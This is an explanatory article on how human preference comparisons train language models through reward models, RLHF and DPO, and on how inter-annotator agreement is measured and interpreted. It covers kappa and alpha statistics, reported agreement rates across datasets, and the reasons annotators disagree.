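# Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Noise Ceiling in Preference-Based Fine-Tuning

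## How human comparisons are used to fine-tune language models

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. People usually make these judgments, and they often disagree about the same pair. Inter-annotator agreement measures how often they make the same choice. It matters for both training and testing because no model can match every label when the labels conflict. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach against such labels.

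A language model normally goes through two other stages before it is trained on human comparisons. Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers. Comparisons are used when good answers are hard to write or check. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one, and that some questions, such as which of two poems is better, have no right answer to train towards.

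When a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers often train on that automatic check alone. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, they often skip preference tuning entirely. They still use it where no program can verify the answer. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage Amazon recipe that ends with preference training, which raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

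### From the annotator's screen to the training file

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before a date at the beach. Summary A, from one model, mentions that this is his first ever date, that he and the girl will cycle there and that he is nervous. Summary B, from another model, leaves out those details but mentions that he met her a few days ago. Both include his questions about what to bring and what to do.

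Annotators are people paid to judge model responses. On the website that Stiennon and colleagues built, annotators first read two summaries of a post without seeing the post and wrote down what they took them to mean. They then compared the summaries, marking on a 9-point scale how confident they were that one was better than the other. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, choose one of two possible replies to continue with. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

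The training file omits much of what the annotator expressed. Bai and colleagues recorded how strong each preference was, dropped the comparisons at the weakest setting, and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces graded judgments to a chosen and a rejected response. If our annotator picks A, the file gains a row, called a preference pair, containing the prompt x, the preferred response y_w (w for winner) and the rejected response y_l (l for loser). The row is the same whether the annotator leaned towards A or was certain of it.

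### From choices to scores

To learn from these rows, a model needs some assumption about how choices arise. Nearly all the methods use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r and makes the chance of choosing one response over another depend on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues set one by shifting the scores so that the summaries written by the original posters averaged zero.

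The formula allows for disagreement. If 70 annotators in 100 choose A, the gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But it treats the other 30 choices as chance, whether they came from careless clicking or from people who consistently want something else in a summary. It also ranks all responses to a prompt on a single scale from worst to best. Lambert objects that real preferences change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions that must be compressed into a single number.

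The scores come from a reward model. Researchers usually build one from the supervised model, replacing the last layer, which predicts tokens, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on the preference pairs with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin, the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the annotator's choice. Suppose the annotator preferred summary A, but the reward model scores A at 0.3 and B at 0.8. The margin is −0.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is 38%, and the loss is 0.97. The next update raises A's score relative to B's. This update is weighted by σ(−margin), the probability the reward model gave to the opposite choice, which is 62% here. At a margin of +3, the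 weight would be only 5%. It never reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss on that comparison.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the trained scores behave like probabilities by comparing the gap between two scores with how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring reply. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed the logistic curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. These results are decent support for the Bradley-Terry model as a description of how a crowd chooses on average, at least for responses like those in the training data. Bai and colleagues found significant calibration failures once training had pushed the scores much higher.

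### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model now takes the annotator's place. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The choice between the two beach summaries therefore affects the language model only indirectly, by slightly shifting the weights of the reward model, which then scores text that no annotator has seen.

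A language model trained on the score alone can wander into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the supervised one. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y on prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the starting model's probability. The full reward is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

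If training has made a response more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm is positive and the response loses some of its reward. The average of this log-ratio over the model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

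The coefficient β sets how heavily the model is penalized for diverging from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 in three runs with the same starting model and the same reward model. The trained models ended at divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, is the best known of a family of direct preference losses, which apply to the language model itself. The derivation begins with the goal that RLHF already has, a high average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. For any reward r, one can write down the model that achieves this goal best:

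π_opt(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model, π_opt, multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, the goal equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π_opt. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_opt, so no other model does better. A smaller β lets the reward shift the probabilities further. If A's reward is one point above B's, the best model multiplies the starting odds of A against B by about 7 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

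As it stands the formula is of little practical use, since nobody can add up Z(x) over all possible texts. But one can turn it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and Z(x) is the same for both responses because they answer the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the annotator's choice that contains nothing except the probabilities of two language models. The last step is to substitute the model in training for π_opt and fit it to the recorded choices:

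DPO loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x) ) )

In effect, β times the log-ratio of the trained model to the starting model has replaced the reward.

In the beach summary example, the two models are identical before the first update, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69, as for every other pair. If training then raises the log-probability of summary A by 2 and lowers that of B by 3, the margin with β at 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, is 2.5 and the loss falls to 0.08. With β at 0.1, their usual setting, the same change yields a margin of only 0.5 and a loss of 0.47, so the loss can still fall a good deal if the model moves further. A small β therefore lets the model move far from its starting point, as it does in RLHF.

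Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred text and lowers that of the rejected text. Its weight is again σ(−margin), multiplied by β. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could badly degrade the model. In their samples, the degraded model produced summaries that repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

### What the two routes share

RLHF and DPO therefore apply the same logistic loss, −log σ(margin), to the same comparisons. This loss is contrastive, meaning that it raises one response's score relative to the other's and does not set a target for either score by itself. One difference is that RLHF uses the loss to train a separate network that only outputs scores. In DPO, the score is the language model's own log-ratio, so fitting a label means changing how likely the model is to write those exact two responses.

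RLHF also differs from DPO in having a second round of training, on newly generated responses, whereas standard DPO ends after training on the collected comparisons. The extra round is computationally demanding. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF must hold four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO's log-ratio can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the predicted choices nor the best model. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to those of a PPO-trained model 58% of the time. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless argue that a separate reward model smooths out noisy labels, while DPO is highly sensitive to them. If they are right, the difference must come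 from what the loss acts on or from the training that follows, because the loss has the same shape in both methods.

### One label per pair

Neither loss accounts for how many people would have made the same choice, and most projects didn't collect that information. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, even though their annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also usually collected one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. They gave each annotator some questions from a shared pool, 10 to 20% of the total, which let them measure agreement on a small part of the data.

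Even when several people judge the same pair, preference datasets often don't keep their separate answers. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, observe that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several annotators' judgments into a single consensus label. Nvidia first released its HelpSteer2 dataset with only the average of the annotators' scores and added the individual judgments in a later update. MultiPref, another public dataset, has four judgments for every comparison, but the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) kept only one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate typical RLHF data.

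Some developers now do without human annotators at this stage. The open model Olmo 3 was trained with DPO on about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), a heuristic supplied 125,000 of them and a GPT model judged another 125,000. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO helped only when the two responses differed clearly in quality. People would probably also disagree least on those pairs, though the dataset does not record human disagreement.

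Suppose ten people had compared the two beach summaries and six had preferred A. With one label per pair, the file would contain either "A over B" or "B over A", depending on who labeled it. Either row would look the same as one on which all ten people agreed, and both training routes would treat it the same way. If many rows are like this, what can a model learn from the file, and how could anyone tell whether it had learned it?

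## Measuring agreement between annotators

To measure disagreement, researchers have at least two people judge the same pairs and count how often their choices match. The result is raw agreement:

A = (pairs on which both people made the same choice) / (pairs that both people judged)

If more than two people judged each pair, researchers usually average A over every combination of two annotators. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another on 72% of the summary comparisons they shared, and Ouyang and colleagues measured 73% agreement among theirs.

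Raw agreement doesn't account for how often annotators would agree by chance. Two people who ignored the text and flipped coins would agree on about half of two-way choices. If they could also answer "tie" and picked among the three answers at random, equally often, they would agree about a third of the time. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore weak for a choice between two answers but respectable for a choice among five.

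### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

C is chance agreement, the rate at which two people would agree if their choices had nothing to do with each other. Cohen estimated it from each person's own habits. If one annotator chooses the response on the left with frequency p and the other with frequency q, then

C = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

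With more than two possible answers, C is the sum of such products over all the answers. Kappa is 0 when two people agree exactly as often as expected by chance, 1 when they always agree, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs:

| | Second annotator chose left | Second annotator chose right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose left | 38 | 12 | 50 |
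| First annotator chose right | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 38 + 35 = 73 of the 100 pairs, so the observed agreement A is 0.73. Chance agreement is 0.50 × 0.53 + 0.50 × 0.47 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, so the annotators achieved 46% of the possible agreement above chance.

Chance agreement came out at one half because the first annotator chose each side equally often. Randomizing the order of the responses makes this roughly true in general. The better response is then on the left half of the time, so someone who judges only the text will choose left about half of the time. With C at one half, the formula reduces to

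κ = 2A − 1

Raw agreement of 63% gives a kappa of 0.26, 80% gives 0.60 and 90% gives 0.80. The relation fits real data fairly well. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, three people chose between responses in the same conversations. Raw agreement for each pair of people was 61.2%, 49.1% and 62.6%. The formula predicts kappas of 0.22, −0.02 and 0.25, and the reported values are 0.21, −0.02 and 0.23.

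The relation becomes less exact if both annotators favour the same side. If they choose it at rates of ½ + a and ½ + b, chance agreement is ½ + 2ab. MultiPref, the public dataset with four judgments per comparison, leans towards response B. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) counted 1.78 labels for B for every label for response A. Two annotators who both leaned that far would agree 54% of the time by chance, and raw agreement of 73% would then give a kappa of 0.41 instead of 0.46.

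Kappa also depends on how the choices are labeled. Suppose that each of the 100 pairs above compared a new model's output with an old model's, and that both annotators chose the new model 67 times, both chose the old one 6 times, and they disagreed 27 times. Raw agreement is still 73%. But if we record the same choices as "new" and "old" instead of "left" and "right", chance agreement rises to about 69% and kappa falls to 0.14. This second kappa is lower because its chance correction removes the agreement expected from the annotators' shared preference for the new model. The left-right version is more useful for preference training, because that shared preference is part of what the reward model should learn.

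*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, contains an extreme case. Two annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgments about whether a preference applied, with a kappa of 0.985, equal to 2A − 1. On another question they agreed 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because nearly every answer fell into one category, which put chance agreement at 97.77%. There were too few exceptions to show whether the annotators would agree on them, so the low kappa is not evidence of careless work.

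### More annotators and graded answers

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. It uses the same formula, but A is the share of annotator pairs who agree on an item, averaged over items, and C is calculated from how often the whole panel used each answer. With three annotators and two answers, a unanimous item counts as 1 and a two-to-one split counts as ⅓, because only one of the three pairs agrees. If 60 of 100 items are unanimous and the other 40 are split, raw agreement is 73%.

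In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators gave identical labels to 70 of 100 comparisons and three different labels to 5, for a raw agreement of about 78%. They chose from four labels, including two kinds of tie, so chance agreement was about 25% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. With a two-way choice, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.57.

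Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators, even if some skipped items, and researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. If all kinds count equally, alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa in a large sample. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports both for 400 comparisons of replies in dementia-care conversations, each judged by three people. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and alpha was 0.59. Alpha was probably higher because it treated the labels as ordered, so that opposite choices counted for more than neighboring ones.

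Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. MultiPref has a five-point scale: A clearly better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, B clearly better. The penalty is 1 for neighboring answers, 4 for "slightly A" against "slightly B", and 16 for "clearly A" against "clearly B". Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the total observed penalty to the total penalty expected by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, reported 0.890 for a later Nvidia dataset.

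One cannot convert a weighted kappa into raw agreement. Suppose two annotators prefer the same response 73% of the time. If they use only the two ends of the five-point scale, equally often, their weighted kappa is 0.46. Now suppose they choose the same end of the scale on 46 of 100 response pairs and each pick "slightly A" or "slightly B" at random on the other 54. They still prefer the same response 73% of the time (46 plus half of 54), but their weighted kappa is 0.77 because all their disagreements are small. In both cases, the annotators' labels conflict on 27% of response pairs once the answers are reduced to a chosen and a rejected response.

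### Reported figures

The table below runs from oldest to newest. Its figures for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for comparing chatbots, come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Kappas marked "≈" are converted from raw agreement, assuming chance agreement of one half, or one third where ties count as an answer.

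| Source | Task | Annotators | Scale and ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Hired annotators with one another | 9-point scale reduced to a choice; no indifferent answers | 72% (κ ≈ 0.44) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Responses to customers' instructions | Screened annotators with one another; a second, unscreened group | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses; ties possible | 72.6% (κ ≈ 0.45); 77.3% (κ ≈ 0.55) |
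| Bai and colleagues | Chat replies | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers, about 320 samples | Two-way choice; no ties or weakest preferences | About 63% (κ ≈ 0.26) |
| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Answers to MT-Bench questions, first turn | 58 experts, mostly graduate students | A, B or tie | 63% with ties (κ ≈ 0.45); 81% without (κ ≈ 0.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | MultiPref: open-ended requests | Four per pair | Five points, including ties | Weighted κ 0.268 |
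| Zhang and colleagues | HelpSteer2: open-ended requests | Three to five per pair, all kept | Difference between two 1–5 ratings; equal ratings are ties | Weighted κ 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues | General, science, coding and multilingual requests | Three to five per pair, the closest three kept | Six points, no tie option; no heavily disputed pairs | Weighted κ 0.890 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness of arguments | Study participants with one another | Choice between two arguments | 56.0%; α 0.118 |
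| *AttuneBench* | Emotionally intelligent responses | Three people, two at a time | Two-way choice | 49% to 63%; κ −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Replies in dementia care | Three per pair, 400 pairs | Three ordered labels | Fleiss' κ 0.52; α 0.59 |
| *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* | Comparisons under a fixed protocol | Three per pair, 100 pairs | Four labels, two of them ties | Fleiss' κ 0.71 |

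The last column is not a sound basis for ranking these datasets, because much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The tasks also differ, and people have more reasons to disagree about a persuasive argument than about a summary.

### What raises the figure

The treatment of ties has a large effect on measured agreement. On MT-Bench, human experts agreed 63% of the time when ties counted as an answer and 81% with ties excluded. Excluding ties also raises chance agreement from a third to a half, but this explains only part of the increase, since kappa still rises from about 0.45 to 0.62. It also cuts the number of votes by about a third, from 721 to 479, and the excluded votes probably come from the closest comparisons.

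Each comparison in MultiPref has two judgments from crowdworkers and two from experts, and the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Jha needed a rule for splits to give each group a single label. The share of comparisons on which experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% under four different rules, all applied to the same 10,461 comparisons. A disagreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tie rule is reported with it.

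Discarding disputed items can raise agreement further. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports weighted kappa at each stage, though for ratings of single responses rather than pairs. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who seldom agreed with others, and kept only the closest three of up to five ratings. That increase reflects both better annotation and selection. Kappa then rose to 0.791 through selection alone, when the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings still differed by more than two points. Over the whole project, the team and its vendor excluded about half of all annotations.

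Under the closest-three rule, five people who flipped coins instead of reading would have a measured agreement of 100%, because at least three of them would always match. Nvidia's procedure was much milder. Its annotators used graded scales, and the average of 3.41 annotators per sample suggests that only about a fifth of the HelpSteer2 samples went to two extra annotators. But those were the samples on which the first three had disagreed most.

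Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of filter to HelpSteer3-Preference and give it as one reason for their kappa of 0.890, along with strict recruitment and quality control. They also report 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier filtered collection of direct comparisons. Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 for HelpSteer2 with every annotation kept. Filtering probably explains much of that gap, but not necessarily all of it, because HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately instead of stating a preference.

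Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared. Stiennon and colleagues found that it ranged from about 65% for their least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, to about 85% for their most proficient annotators on the easiest comparisons. Agreement for their own researchers ranged from 65% to 80%, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. In the dementia-care study, kappa was 0.78 when one of the two systems was clearly weaker, against 0.52 overall. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 samples were unusually bad by chance, because their reward model was also several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

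Jha's results are an exception. Expert and crowd labels differed on 48% to 51% of the MultiPref comparisons, whether the two models were close in overall quality or far apart. This may be because a better model doesn't give a clearly better answer to every prompt, so the gap between two models may be a poor guide to how hard a particular pair of answers is to judge.

Finally, some studies compare individuals with a majority. Suppose seven people in ten prefer response A. Two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but one person matches the majority 70% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed on 56.0% of the arguments, whereas a language model acting as judge matched the human majority on 72.0%. A fairer human figure to compare with the model's is 65.2%, the average share of people judging a pair of arguments who were in its majority. *STATe-of-Thoughts*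 also reports a better test, which left one person out and compared both that person and the model with everyone else. The model did at least as well as that person in 84.1% of these comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar effect among their annotators, whose agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% when they took the majority of three labels.

Excluding the filtered datasets and the MT-Bench figure without ties, most reported agreement rates between two individuals making a two-way choice lie between about 55% and 77%, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.1 to 0.55.

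### The 0.6 threshold

Researchers often treat a kappa above about 0.6 as good enough. This threshold comes from a scale J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, which calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They based these boundaries on personal opinion and offered no evidence for them. Fleiss called anything from 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good. Social scientists who follow Krippendorff usually want an alpha of at least 0.80, accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions and discard anything lower. The two annotators in the worked example, with an agreement of 0.46, would rate as fair to good on Fleiss's scale but fall below Krippendorff's minimum.

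For a two-way choice in random order, a kappa of 0.6 means that two people agree on 80% of pairs. The mathematics of kappa gives no reason to choose 80% as the threshold. Small samples also make the threshold hard to apply. With 100 pairs and 73% raw agreement, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.29 to 0.63, or from "fair" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Training results don't support a cutoff at 0.6 either. The early OpenAI and Anthropic datasets were well below it, and all three projects trained models that people preferred to the ones they started from. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding annotators with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model, and that keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. Nvidia's *HelpSteer2*, by contrast, considered agreement crucial for training. A reward model trained on its data scored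 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, while the same base model trained on Anthropic's data scored 73.9%. But Nvidia's data also had responses from stronger models and numerical ratings instead of choices, so higher agreement may explain only some of the difference.

Labels can be wrong even when kappa is high. In *TaP* (2025), language models acting as annotators agreed on more than 90% of 300 pairs, well above the rate among the human annotators. Models trained on similar text could easily make the same mistakes, and their agreement would not reveal them.

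Justifying a threshold would require measuring how much worse the trained model gets on a particular task as agreement falls. Even then, the threshold might not apply to another dataset with the same kappa, because kappa doesn't distinguish mistakes from real differences in preference. The 27 disagreements in the worked example could be either.

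## Why annotators disagree

Suppose one annotator prefers beach summary A and another prefers B. This could happen in at least four ways. One of them may have made a mistake, such as skimming a summary or clicking on the wrong side. They may have read the question differently, with one taking "better" to mean more complete and the other more concise. They may want different things from a summary, if one thinks the young man's nerves are central to the post and the other thinks they are padding. Or one of them may have had no settled view and chosen A because the word "nervous" happened to stand out, in which case that person might choose B if asked again next week.

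The training file looks the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Attention checks and extra votes reduce the effect of slips. If annotators read the criteria differently, the developer needs to rewrite the criteria. If annotators want different things, the pair is contested, and extra votes only determine whose taste wins. A developer who wants to serve both groups needs a method that represents both. If people have no stable view, there may be nothing worth learning from the pair.

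Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. They expect only noise in a task such as counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, and much more signal in a task such as identifying sexist language. Labeling images falls in between, because an image can be ambiguous even under good guidelines. Comparing two chatbot responses is hard to place on this scale, because one response may get a date wrong, answer a different reading of the question and sound ruder, all at once. The type of task therefore doesn't reveal much about why two annotators disagree.

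### What annotators split over

Zhang and colleagues examined the individual judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to look for causes of disagreement. MultiPref came from 189 annotators on the crowdwork site Prolific, and HelpSteer2 from about 1,000 in the United States, hired through Scale AI. The researchers selected the pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, leaving out those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

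They read 100 of these split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause of the split | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | What it means to "pretend" to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
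| Format | A list or headings for comparing two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more or less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum that one response attempts | 4% | 4% |
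| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | Faulty answers to a question in number theory | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is decent for such an interpretive task, but the samples are too small for the minor differences between categories to mean much.

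Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, since over 75% involve matters such as length, complexity or the reading of an unclear request. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because their categories describe how two responses differ, and the annotators' reasons are inferred from that. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a misclick could look like a dispute about verbosity. The researchers categorized only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Categorizing some pairs on which they agreed would have shown whether differences in length are more common when annotators disagree.

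The row for errors covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have noticed and forgiven, so it doesn't measure annotators' carelessness either. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because Jha found that even the screened experts in MultiPref disagreed on half of the pairs.

### How reward models score split pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can identify pairs on which people would disagree. They trained Bradley-Terry models based on Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate training example. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher, on pairs held out from training.

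| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators split | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Split, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

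The models were less confident about ties, but almost as confident about split pairs as about agreed ones. In MultiPref, they were most confident about pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on all labels lowered confidence everywhere without separating the split pairs from the rest. In principle, two votes against two should pull the predicted probability towards 50%. For a new pair, however, a model has only the text to go on, and these models couldn't predict from it that people would split.

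A single score also cannot distinguish indifference from division. If everyone finds two responses equally good, their scores should be equal, and the same is true if half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The difference between the two rewards then follows a normal distribution with

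mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Training sets the correlation ρ higher for pairs that more annotators called a tie. A difference between the two responses' scores counts as a tie if it is within 0.5 of zero, a slight preference if it is between 0.5 and 1.5 in size, and a strong preference if it is larger. The model predicts the share of annotators who will give each answer, and training fits these shares to the actual answers. If the mean scores are equal and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will call it a tie and about 23% will strongly prefer each response.

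The researchers compared methods by how often each ranked a random pair that annotators split on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and the new one 0.615, and they predicted preferences with almost the same accuracy (66.3% and 66.4%). On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.582. A third model, which predicted the distribution of the 1-to-5 ratings, scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2 but was about two points less accurate than the ordinary model. This is real progress, but a detector that gets the order wrong nearly four times in ten is better suited to choosing pairs for extra annotation than to deciding which ones are contested.

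### Differences between people

Better evidence of real differences in taste and values comes from studies that recorded who the annotators were. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Beforehand, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings of how important it was that a model reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely. Participants' preferences also differed when they gave the same prompt, as when seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

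*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had the same 100 people rate 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The prompts were mostly borderline cases, chosen to provoke disagreement. People with more experience of toxicity online gave higher ratings, while those who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. Random slips could not produce this pattern, so at least some of the disagreement is systematic.

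Annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% once the analysis allowed traits to interact, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts. Some of the effect of traits may come from how people use the rating scale. Someone who rates everything ten points higher than average would still make the same choices between pairs. The unexplained variance could reflect both values that the survey did not measure and inconsistency.

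### Asking the same person again

To separate differences between annotators from inconsistency within one annotator, researchers can show people the same item twice. The rate at which a person repeats the same judgment is called intra-annotator consistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one of which was written with access to stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same", which was also an option. With only ten participants, the true rate could be under 60% or nearly 80%.

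Even so, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions. Suppose everyone prefers the same response but chooses it only 80% of the time. One person asked twice would give the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and so would two people asked once each. Inconsistency within each person could therefore limit agreement between people to 68% even if their tastes were identical. That is well within the 55% to 77% range found in most preference projects. Zhang and colleagues had only one judgment per person on each pair, so they could not tell how much of the disagreement came from this inconsistency.

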